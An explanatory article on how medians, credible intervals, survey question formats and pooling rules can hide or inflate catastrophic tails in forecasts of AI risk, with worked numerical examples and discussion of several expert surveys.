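# How medians and credible intervals hide catastrophic tails in AI forecasts

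## What a median and a credible interval leave out

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when an ability will arrive, how large its effects will be, or how likely it is to lead to catastrophe. Their work usually reaches the public as a central estimate, such as a median year or a median probability, often with a range. Both the estimate and the range can be correct without showing that the forecaster sees a small chance of disaster, largely because of how medians and ranges are calculated.

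Such figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed the warning. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford responded by asking what a sensible estimate would even look like. The same week, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave a much lower figure. The median expert on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, had put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe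 by 2050 at 2%.

Hubinger's 10% and the median expert's 2% can't be compared directly because they cover different events and horizons. Hubinger meant the death of everyone within about ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the panel's event as a disaster that, within five years, kills more than a tenth of the people alive when those five years began. Extinction by 2036 would count as the panel's event, which has a horizon of 2050, so anyone who gives extinction by 2036 more than 10% must give the panel's event at least as much. Hubinger and the median expert therefore differ by at least a factor of five on the panel's event.

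Other figures from that month are harder to compare. Insiders use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Even reports of the same forecast can describe different events. Axios gives the 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the chance that things go "really, really badly", while the Forecasting Research Institute, linking to an earlier Axios report, gives it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, offered no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk"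 of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. He may be right, but the figure in a headline is calculated the same way from wild guesses as from careful estimates.

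### Events, amounts, dates and people

Hubinger's 10% and the panel's 2% are event probabilities, meaning that each is the chance that a yes-or-no outcome happens by a deadline. A forecast of an amount or a date needs more than one number because the quantity can take many values. A distribution spreads the forecaster's probability over those values. Percentiles mark positions along the distribution, so the quantity has a 90% chance of falling at or below its 90th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile. The mean is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its probability, and when the quantity is a loss, the mean is called the expected loss. A credible interval is a range that, in the forecaster's judgment, contains the quantity with a stated probability. The usual 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where values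 are unlikely but often extreme.

The panel's survey of May and June 2026 has examples of each type. On amounts, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and the experts saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. So $93 billion is the 75th percentile, and the 25% chance of losses at least that large is the exceedance probability. On dates, the median expert gave 25% odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The middle half of that forecast spans six years. The last quarter stretches from 2034 to never, and a median date of 2030 gives no information about it. The worrying end of a date forecast depends on the subject, and for the arrival of a dangerous ability it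 is the early end.

Some event probabilities are exceedance probabilities, which give the chance that harm reaches a threshold but not how far it might go beyond it. The same experts gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. An accident that kills 60 people and a global disaster would both count as a yes. Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that a person can be good at yes-or-no forecasts and bad at judging exposure to harm, because the exposure depends on how large the harm is. Taleb concedes that the difference can be marginal for quantities that follow a bell curve. It grows where the distribution has a fat tail, one that thins so slowly that rare extremes can dominate the mean.

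The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for running forecasting tournaments, and several colleagues called this contrast a false dichotomy and argued that event probabilities from tournaments can inform judgments of tail risk. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) answered in *The Probability Conflation* that a probability can only move between 0 and 1 and so has thin tails whatever the subject, while the loss behind it may have no such limit. Both sides are partly right. For any loss that cannot go below zero, the expected loss equals the area under a curve showing the chance that the loss exceeds each possible amount. A series of event questions at rising thresholds can therefore recover the expected loss if the thresholds go high enough, but a single event probability cannot.

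The panel's 2% is a median over people. It is the middle value of the experts' event probabilities, which is different from the median of one person's distribution over losses. Spread can likewise come from a forecaster's own uncertainty or from disagreement between forecasters. When the institute put a similar question to four AI models in September 2026, the median answer for 2050 was 6% and the answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. All of that spread is disagreement, since each model gave one number. When experts give whole distributions, both sources contribute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. A chart showing only the experts' medians would leave out each expert's own uncertainty, and so about half of that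 variation.

### A 3% catastrophe in numbers

Suppose a forecaster considers two scenarios for the loss from some technology. In the ordinary scenario, which has a 97% probability, the loss follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve and the loss itself has a long right tail. This distribution has a median of 1, in arbitrary units, and a 90% interval from 0.30 to 3.3. In the catastrophic scenario, which has a 3% probability, the loss is 100. The forecaster's full view is a mixture distribution, which combines the distributions for the two scenarios, weighted by their probabilities.

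The ordinary branch alone has a mean of 1.3, a little above its median because of its long right tail. The next step is to add the 3% catastrophe branch and recalculate the summaries.

Half of the total probability lies below the new median. The catastrophe sits far above the median, so that half comes entirely from the ordinary branch, which now holds only 97% of the total. The median therefore moves to the ordinary branch's 51.5th percentile (0.50 divided by 0.97), which is 1.03. By the same calculation, the lower end of the interval moves from 0.30 to 0.31, and the upper end moves from 3.3 to 4.4, the ordinary branch's 97.9th percentile. A reader who saw the forecast change from "1.0, with a 90% interval of 0.30 to 3.3" to "1.0, with a 90% interval of 0.31 to 4.4" would conclude that the forecaster had become slightly less sure.

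The mean, by contrast, rises to 0.97 × 1.30 + 0.03 × 100, or about 4.3, more than three times what it was. The catastrophe contributes 3 of that 4.3, so 70% of the expected loss now lies in a branch that barely changes the median or the interval.

The calculation of the median and the interval never used the catastrophe's size of 100, only the fact that it was above 4.4. If the size were 10, the median and both ends of the interval would stay the same, while the mean would drop to about 1.6. If it were 10,000, the median and interval would still not change, but the mean would rise to about 301. A median depends only on how much probability lies on either side of it, so the distance to the extremes cannot affect it.

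A 90% interval with equal tails excludes 5% of the probability at each end, so it leaves out a 3% catastrophe. If the forecaster raises the catastrophe's probability to 4.9%, the upper end of the interval rises to about 9. At 5.1% it jumps to 100. A forecaster who gave the catastrophe 10%, Hubinger's floor for extinction, would publish a median of 1.11 and an interval that reached 100. One who gave it the panel's 2% would publish a median of about 1.02 and an interval that stopped at 3.9.

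The choice of a 90% interval is arbitrary. If the forecaster who gives catastrophe a 3% chance reported a 95% interval instead, which leaves out 2.5% at each end, the same beliefs would produce a range of 0.24 to 100 rather than 0.31 to 4.4. Probably few readers who saw these ranges in separate documents would guess that they came from the same forecast.

The median is still a good statistic, and statisticians like it because it is stable. The mean in the example depends almost entirely on two inputs, the 3% probability and the 100, and in a real forecast about AI both would be guesses. If the probability is 1%, the mean is 2.3; if it is 6%, the mean is 7.2. One careless answer with a few extra zeros can change the mean enormously, and for some fat-tailed distributions the mean is infinite, a possibility that has divided climate economists. Most mistakes about the catastrophe would barely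 affect the reported median of 1.03, but the median would also stay the same if the catastrophe were a hundred times worse.

### Which summary answers which question

Statisticians work out what a summary is good for by choosing a penalty for error and finding which summary makes the average penalty smallest. Tilmann Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) sets out the standard results. The median minimizes the average absolute error, which is the distance between the reported value and the outcome, while the mean minimizes the average squared error.

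The median minimizes expected absolute error because raising the forecast by a small step adds one step of error if the outcome is lower and removes one step if it is higher. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, which stops being true at the median. Distance doesn't matter, so an outcome of 100 has no more influence on the forecast than an equally likely outcome of 2. Under squared error, influence grows in proportion to distance, so an outcome 96 units away has 96 times the influence of an equally likely outcome one unit away, and the best forecast is the mean.

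In the worked example, reporting the median of 1.03 gives an average absolute error of 3.6, while reporting the mean of 4.3 gives 5.8. The mean does better on average squared error, with about 285 compared to about 295 for the median. Neither report is a mistake, since which one is better depends on how error is measured.

Gneiting uses a simulation to show how misleading a ranking of forecasters can be when they aren't told how they will be scored. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset's value 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and always reports the true mean, the "pessimist" always reports 0.05, and the "optimist" always reports 5. The statistician wins easily on squared error, with an average of 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist wins on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist wins when the penalty is the error relative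 to the forecast. The statistician loses on absolute error despite perfect knowledge of the process because the best forecast under that measure is the median, which for this asset is less than half the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported medians would have scored 0.86.

Surveys often don't specify which summary of a forecast respondents should give. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that when someone asks for a "best prediction" without defining "best", some respondents may give their mean, some their median or most likely value, and some a higher or lower percentile because they worry more about one kind of error than the other. A collection of such answers has no clear meaning, even when pooled.

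A median is roughly the value that is as likely to be too high as too low. For a reader who wants a typical figure for next year's cybercrime losses, it may be the best thing to know. But a government deciding what loss to plan for also has to consider that preparing too little for a catastrophe usually costs far more than preparing too much. Gneiting's results also cover lopsided penalties like these, for which the best report is a percentile determined by the ratio of the two costs. If each unit of under-preparation costs 19 times as much as a unit of over-preparation, the best report is the 95th percentile, which is 4.4 in the example. If it costs 49 times as much, the best report is the 98th percentile, which is 100. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in both cases, and a published median of 1.03 would not help the planner in either.

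### The average of the worst cases

Banks ran into a version of this problem in the 1990s. Their standard measure of risk, Value at Risk, is a percentile of the loss distribution. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) points out that this percentile is only the minimum loss in the worst 5% (or 1%) of cases, though it was the figure risk managers asked for most often. Two portfolios can have the same Value at Risk and very different losses beyond it. The paper proposes using the expected loss in those worst cases instead, which it calls expected shortfall.

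The expected shortfall of a sample is the average of its worst 5% of outcomes. For the mixture, the worst 5% of the probability consists of the whole catastrophe branch, which is 3%, and 2% from the top of the ordinary branch, where losses exceed 4.4 and average about 6. The expected shortfall is therefore (0.03 × 100 + 0.02 × 6) / 0.05, or about 62.

| Forecast | Median | 90% interval | Mean | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
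|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses only | 1.00 | 0.30 to 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| With a 3% catastrophe of size 10 | 1.03 | 0.31 to 4.4 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| With a 3% catastrophe of size 100 | 1.03 | 0.31 to 4.4 | 4.3 | 62 |

The two lower rows have the same median and interval, but their values in the last column differ by a factor of seven. People in finance still want the measure in that column because it shows such differences. *Expected Shortfall Factor Models* (2026) makes the same point about returns that share a percentile but differ in how bad the losses beyond it are.

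The 3% branch has three times the probability needed to fill the worst 1% of cases. The follow-up paper *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) settled on a definition that counts only as much of a branch's probability as the chosen percentage needs, which here gives 100 for the worst 1%. Expected shortfall then changes smoothly with the percentage, without the sudden jump that the interval has at 5%. Averaging over the worst 10% gives 33, compared with 62 for the worst 5%, so an expected shortfall means little without its percentage.

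A second weakness of percentiles, and the one that most troubled Acerbi and Tasche, is that the percentile of two combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate percentiles. If two independent technologies each have the loss distribution of the example, each has a 95th percentile of 4.4, and someone adding them up might set aside 8.8. But the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 5.9%, which is more than the 5% that the percentile ignores, so the 95th percentile of the combined loss is about 100. Two reports could each give an upper bound of 4.4 in good faith, and a reader who added them would underestimate the combined bound by a factor of more than ten. Expected shortfall avoids this problem here, since it is 62 for each technology alone and about 103 for the two together, which is less than the sum.

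Expected shortfall has a drawback for forecasting. Gneiting reports that no penalty makes the honest expected shortfall always a forecaster's single best report, although such penalties exist for the mean and every percentile. A tournament that scored only the expected shortfall therefore could not ensure that honesty was the best policy. Later work by Fissler and Ziegel, which *Expected Shortfall Factor Models* relies on, found that a shared penalty can make honesty the best policy when forecasters report a percentile together with the expected shortfall beyond it. The forecaster in the example would report both 4.4 and 62.

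## How survey questions lose the tail

The forecaster in the worked example had a complete distribution and only had to choose which parts to report. Survey respondents rarely have one in mind. They fill in a few boxes, for questions that many of them have hardly considered, and the design of the boxes affects how much probability they put on extreme outcomes. It can remove part of a tail or add one that nobody quite believes in.

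### Three points and a formula

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One question was when the world would have "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

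Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a whole distribution. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to those three points. The curve has two adjustable numbers, called the shape and the scale. The shape sets how slowly the probability builds up at the start, and the scale stretches the curve along the time axis.

Suppose a respondent gives the milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 53. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 17 passes almost exactly through all three points. It also gives about 1% to the first year and reaches 99% after 96 years, but those two figures come from the formula, not the respondent. Someone who gives 5% to the coming year, because a laboratory may be closer than it admits, could honestly give the same three answers. So could someone who sees a 9% chance that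 machines will never reach the milestone. The researchers would fit the same curve to all three respondents.

A gamma curve approaches 100% over time, whatever its shape and scale, so it leaves no probability for the event never happening. Some respondents tried to express that possibility by typing "never" or "infinity" when asked when the chance would reach a given level, and the researchers recorded these answers as 100 million years. The exact number made no difference to the results, probably because a curve that passes near someone's 10% and 50% answers reaches practically 100% long before then.

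A gamma curve also has at most one peak. A researcher might think that today's methods will either succeed within about five years or stall, in which case the next chance is decades away. Fitting a gamma curve to that view moves probability out of the two clusters and into the gap between them. A more flexible curve wouldn't help much, since three points can't show where the gap is.

The first few years matter most to a planner worried about a dangerous ability arriving early, but they come before the earliest point that most respondents gave. Even the three points are sometimes unreliable. The researchers had to remove answers from 196 participants whose probabilities fell as the horizon grew longer, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. Seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%, apparently because they treated the horizons as separate periods.

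### Fixing the years or fixing the probabilities

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of two formats for the date questions. Half were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the number of years. The other half were given fixed horizons, which for high-level machine intelligence were 10, 20 and 40 years, and filled in the probabilities. Both formats measure the same curve, so the two groups should have agreed on average. But the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed horizons.

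That 17-year framing effect is larger than the survey's best-known result, a 13-year drop in the pooled date between 2022 and 2023. The earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

One plausible reason for the gap is that respondents take the years listed on a form as a guide to which dates are normal. A person who expects the milestone in six years must give something like 70% or 80% to the shortest horizon, and that may feel extreme. The fixed-years format also doesn't distinguish a breakthrough next year from one nine years away, so the way probability is spread within the first decade comes entirely from the fitted curve.

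The question removes another part of the tail by requiring respondents to assume that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". Their answers are therefore conditional forecasts. Suppose a respondent sees a 20% chance that a war, a pandemic or an AI disaster will stop science before the milestone, and a 90% chance of the milestone by 2080 if nothing does. Under the instructions, the respondent should answer 90%. Their unconditional probability is 72% (80% of 90%), plus any small chance of reaching the milestone by 2080 despite a disruption. The answer leaves out the 20% chance of disruption, which may include the worst futures the respondent can imagine.

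The clause sensibly separates the technical question from politics and bad luck, and the researchers repeat it in their abstract. But a reader who sees only the median date can't tell that it excludes futures in which something went badly wrong first.

Comparing the answers with those to a similar question that lacks the clause is not a reliable way to measure how much the clause matters, because the two questions also define their milestones differently. The survey's other question asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That sounds almost the same as high-level machine intelligence, but its pooled 50% date was 2116, compared with 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. Its 10% date was also later, at 2037 rather than 2027.

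Fear of disruption could explain some of this, and Grace and colleagues list it as a possibility. But the labor question came after several questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think harder about what is difficult to automate. Respondents may also have pictured physical work more readily, or confused what machines could do with what employers would adopt. The two questions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the clause. An experiment could isolate it by asking the same question with and without the clause.

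The survey's main chart of milestones also leaves out half of the pooled probability, because its bars run only from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Another chart has a narrower band around the 2023 pooled forecast than around the 2022 one, which a reader could mistake for growing agreement, but the respondents' own forecasts had not converged. The researchers explain that the band is narrower because more people answered, which made the average respondent's view easier to estimate.

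### Intervals that people draw too narrow

Asking for wider intervals helps only if people know how wide to make them. *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, describes experiments at Harvard in which students gave percentiles for quantities they could only estimate, such as figures from an almanac. Their 98% intervals missed the true value about 40% of the time instead of 2%. After the students saw their results and tried again, the miss rate fell to about 20%, still ten times what it should have been.

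In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked whether people's intervals merely vary in width or are too narrow in general. They found some variation and a good deal more general narrowness. Some intervals were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval that narrow contains the true value about 39% of the time.

The error is worse further into the tail. If a forecaster's whole distribution is 40% as wide as it should be, its 99th percentile will be much too close to the middle, and about 18% of outcomes will exceed what the forecaster regards as a 1-in-100 extreme.

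Soll and Klayman also found that people did better when they answered separate questions about the low end and the high end than when they gave a single range, perhaps because each question makes them search for reasons afresh. AI Impacts' fixed-probabilities format has this advantage because it asks for separate 10%, 50% and 90% answers, but it probably doesn't solve the problem. The experimenters could check people's answers to almanac questions and show them their mistakes, whereas no researcher has had that kind of practice at forecasting the arrival of machines that outperform humans at everything.

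### Five percent or one in 15 million

For yes-or-no events, the respondent gives a single probability, so there is no curve to fit or interval to draw. That probability can still depend heavily on how people have to write it down.

Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the long forecasting tournament they describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. That looked reasonable beside the 6% given by the tournament's experts and the 1% given by its superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments.

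In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes a US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

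The first change is by a factor of 750,000. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance means about 530. Depending on which figure it used, a government could justify almost any precaution or almost none, although both figures came from the same sample of graduates.

Neither number looks much like a considered belief. The second implies that the end of humanity this century is fifty times less likely than one person's death by lightning. The follow-up also combined a new answer format with examples, some of which had very low probabilities. A percentage box encourages whole numbers between 1 and 99, while a "1 in X" box encourages large ones. To separate the effects of the format and the examples, researchers would have to give one group the same examples as percentages and another group the "1 in X" box without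 examples. Karger doesn't claim to know which answer to trust. He told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

AI researchers also gave a median of 5% when AI Impacts asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, but Katja Grace, who leads the survey, thinks their figure is unlikely to collapse in the same way. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny probabilities. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines had presumably come across other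 very unlikely events, yet their figures were similar to those of the other respondents or somewhat higher.

The first argument is a good one against rounding, but rounding can't explain the change among Karger's graduates, whose median was also 5% and still fell to 1 in 15 million. The comparison with people who had thought more is better evidence, though some people may think a lot about AI because they worry about it. Grace also notes that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even if it is real, the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. We would learn more from giving AI researchers the "1 in X" version than from any of these arguments.

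Respondents' answers bunch at round numbers. When AI Impacts asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. It was also 5% when the question covered only the next hundred years. It was 10% when the question specified that the cause had to be human inability to control AI, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. If most people choose from a short mental list such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the median tends to stay where it is or jump to the next number on the list.

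Grace's defence of the survey against another charge, that unworried people had dropped out, shows how heavily answers cluster at 5%. Even if the least worried 5% of respondents had quit and another 5% had skipped the question, she calculates, the true medians would be what now appear as the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both 5% too. The median is therefore robust to missing respondents, but a fair number of researchers could also change their minds without moving it. Because 5% is also the cut-off of a 90% interval, a respondent's preference for round numbers can determine whether the published range includes a catastrophe.

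### What the critics objected to

Headlines in January 2024 reduced the survey to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Several researchers objected to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading them. He thought many came from an "existential-risk perspective" and some forced respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

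Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it applies to a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, where the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%. The three extinction questions don't include that assumption and had similar medians, so it probably doesn't explain the result. Van Erven's complaint is harder to assess. A question with a detailed mechanism might produce better answers, but not necessarily lower ones. The only version that named a cause, the loss of control, had the highest median.

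Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, questions the sample. She points out that the six venues don't include the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspects that junior researchers and people eager to be heard are more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the survey's journal version, published under the same title in 2025, that most groups responded at similar rates.

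The most telling reply is that people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so activists can't be responsible for the figure. But the result would be the same if people simply chose 5% when an event seemed unlikely but too serious to dismiss, and this evidence doesn't rule out that bias.

Dietterich's remaining objection is that most respondents hadn't done a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to back up their numbers. Grace largely accepts this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and defends them mainly because they show that concern is common among AI researchers and are better than the unspoken guesses behind any policy. That is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but it gives little support to treating the 5% figure as precise enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% risk.

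### A hundred points over five levels

Some surveys list the possible answers, which introduces a different kind of framing effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts extinction question by choosing from ranges. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range. Most of the difference from the researchers' 5% may reflect who chose to attend, but the organizers also changed the wording and asked more than two years later. The ranges may have contributed too, but their effect can't be separated from the others.

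*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study and used a scale of harm. It followed the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees an anonymous summary of everyone's answers between rounds. The study covered 24 risks from AI. Each of the 272 experts rated only the risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk they rated, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

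This format has an advantage over asking for a best estimate, because an expert who expects moderate damage can still put 15 points on disaster, and those points count in the results. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would carry on as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks an average of at least 10% for "catastrophic". The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. When they assumed pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the average for every risk was still at least 5%.

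MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, defines catastrophe broadly, with a threshold for each of ten kinds of harm. These include more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent and a global loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level of severity among them. Their points therefore cover the chance that a risk crosses any of the ten thresholds, which is at least as large as the chance that it crosses the one for deaths. An expert who gave 13 points to catastrophe from false information may have been thinking of a breakdown of public trust with no deaths.

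The top level also has the usual limitation of an exceedance probability, since it includes both a $100 billion loss and human extinction. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion don't fit any level. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the "severe" level ending at $10 billion.

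The number of categories on a form also affects forecasts, because people drift towards giving each category an equal share. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed this in five studies in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. In related experiments, asking whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the week pulled answers towards one half, while asking which day would be the hottest pulled them towards one seventh. If a form lists five levels of harm, the equal share is 20%, so the drift raises the probability given to a rare catastrophe. This format can therefore add a tail to the forecast, while other formats can remove one.

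This effect could be large. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a probability judgment as a weighted average of a person's support for an event and a prior that treats all the events as equally likely. If a question lists five outcomes and the equal prior gets half the weight, an expert who believes that catastrophe has a 1% chance would report 10.5%, and one who believes it impossible would report 10%, so a reported 10% would not be evidence of concern.

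The Delphi results rule out a drift that strong, at least for one risk. With precautions in place, the average estimate for catastrophe from competitive dynamics (the race between developers and between states) was 7%. If respondents give some weight to equal shares, that weight times 20% is added to their answer even when their underlying belief is zero, so the average weight can't have been more than about 35%. The figures in the table are worked backwards from the reported averages, assuming that the weight was the same for other risks and without precautions, which nobody has tested.

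| Risk, with business as usual | Reported chance of catastrophe | Underlying belief if equal shares get 20% of the weight | Underlying belief if they get 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 21.9% | 22.3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 15.8% | 14.8% |
| False information | 12.8% | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| Any risk exactly at the 10% line | 10.0% | 7.5% | 4.6% |

The correction barely changes the highest estimates, because they are already close to 20%, but it can cut an estimate near the 10% threshold by more than half. The count of 18 risks above 10% is therefore less reliable than the ranking, since a pull of equal strength on every risk leaves their order unchanged. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*,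 the summary page for a wider audience, leads with the count and adds that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk-governance frameworks.

Real concern and drift towards equal shares would produce many of the same answers, and the published data can't fully separate them. The experts clearly didn't just spread their points evenly, because their averages differ between risks and the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% when they assumed precautions. Fox and Clemen found that the drift weakens as people know more about a subject, so it should be weaker in a panel that rated only its own fields. But they found the drift even among top experts in decision analysis, and knowing a lot about misinformation doesn't tell anyone how often it causes a catastrophe, since there is no record to learn from.

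Other features of the panel could also have raised the figures. Some experts had nominated themselves, and people who specialize in a risk may worry about it more than most. The experts also disagreed most about how many points to assign to catastrophe, and a minority with very high answers can raise an average considerably. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those tournaments used a threshold of around 800 million deaths, so their lower estimates don't show that the Delphi panel exaggerated.

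A direct test would change only the number of boxes. Researchers could give half of a panel the five-level scale for deaths alone, and give the other half a version that splits the top level into one to ten million deaths, ten to a hundred million, and more than a hundred million. Someone who spread their points evenly would then give three sevenths of them to outcomes above a million deaths, instead of one fifth. If the second group gave those outcomes more points in total, the difference would measure how much the number of boxes affects the probability assigned to the tail.

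## Combining experts' probabilities of a catastrophe

Experts give different answers even to a perfectly worded question, but most readers will see a single number. Combining the forecasts into that number is called pooling. Common pooling rules can give results that differ by a factor of four on the same answers, and they differ most when the event is unlikely and a minority of the experts are very worried.

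### Three rules and ten forecasters

Suppose ten forecasters give the following probabilities for a catastrophe: 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%.

With an even number of forecasters, the median is halfway between the middle two answers. Here those are 2% and 3%, so the median is 2.5%.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n. Statisticians also call this rule the linear pool. The ten answers add up to 101.7%, so the mean is 10.2%.

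The geometric mean of odds is calculated from each expert's odds, o = p / (1 − p), which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 1% means odds of 1/99. The pooled odds are the nth root of the product of all n experts' odds, O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. The pooled probability is then P = O / (1 + O). In the example, O is 0.0246 and P is 2.4%.

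| The ten answers | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 2.5% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| One 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

Neither change affects the median. The worried forecaster raises the arithmetic mean a lot, while the confident one barely lowers it, since the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001% is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so one answer a thousand times lower halves the pooled odds, even though the other nine are unchanged.

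A single extreme answer can distort the mean of a probability much less than the mean of a loss, because nobody can answer more than 100%. One person among ten can shift the mean by at most 10 percentage points, and one among a thousand by at most 0.1.

### Equal medians with unequal means

AI Impacts' 2023 survey has a similar gap between mean and median. On the question about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, Grace and colleagues report a mean of 16.2%, a median of 5%, and a standard deviation of 23 points. The lower half of the 1,321 answers were all 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean. The upper half therefore contributes at least 13.7 points, so those respondents gave 27% or more on average. A journalist who used the mean instead of the median could have reported a 16% chance that AI wipes out or disempowers humanity.

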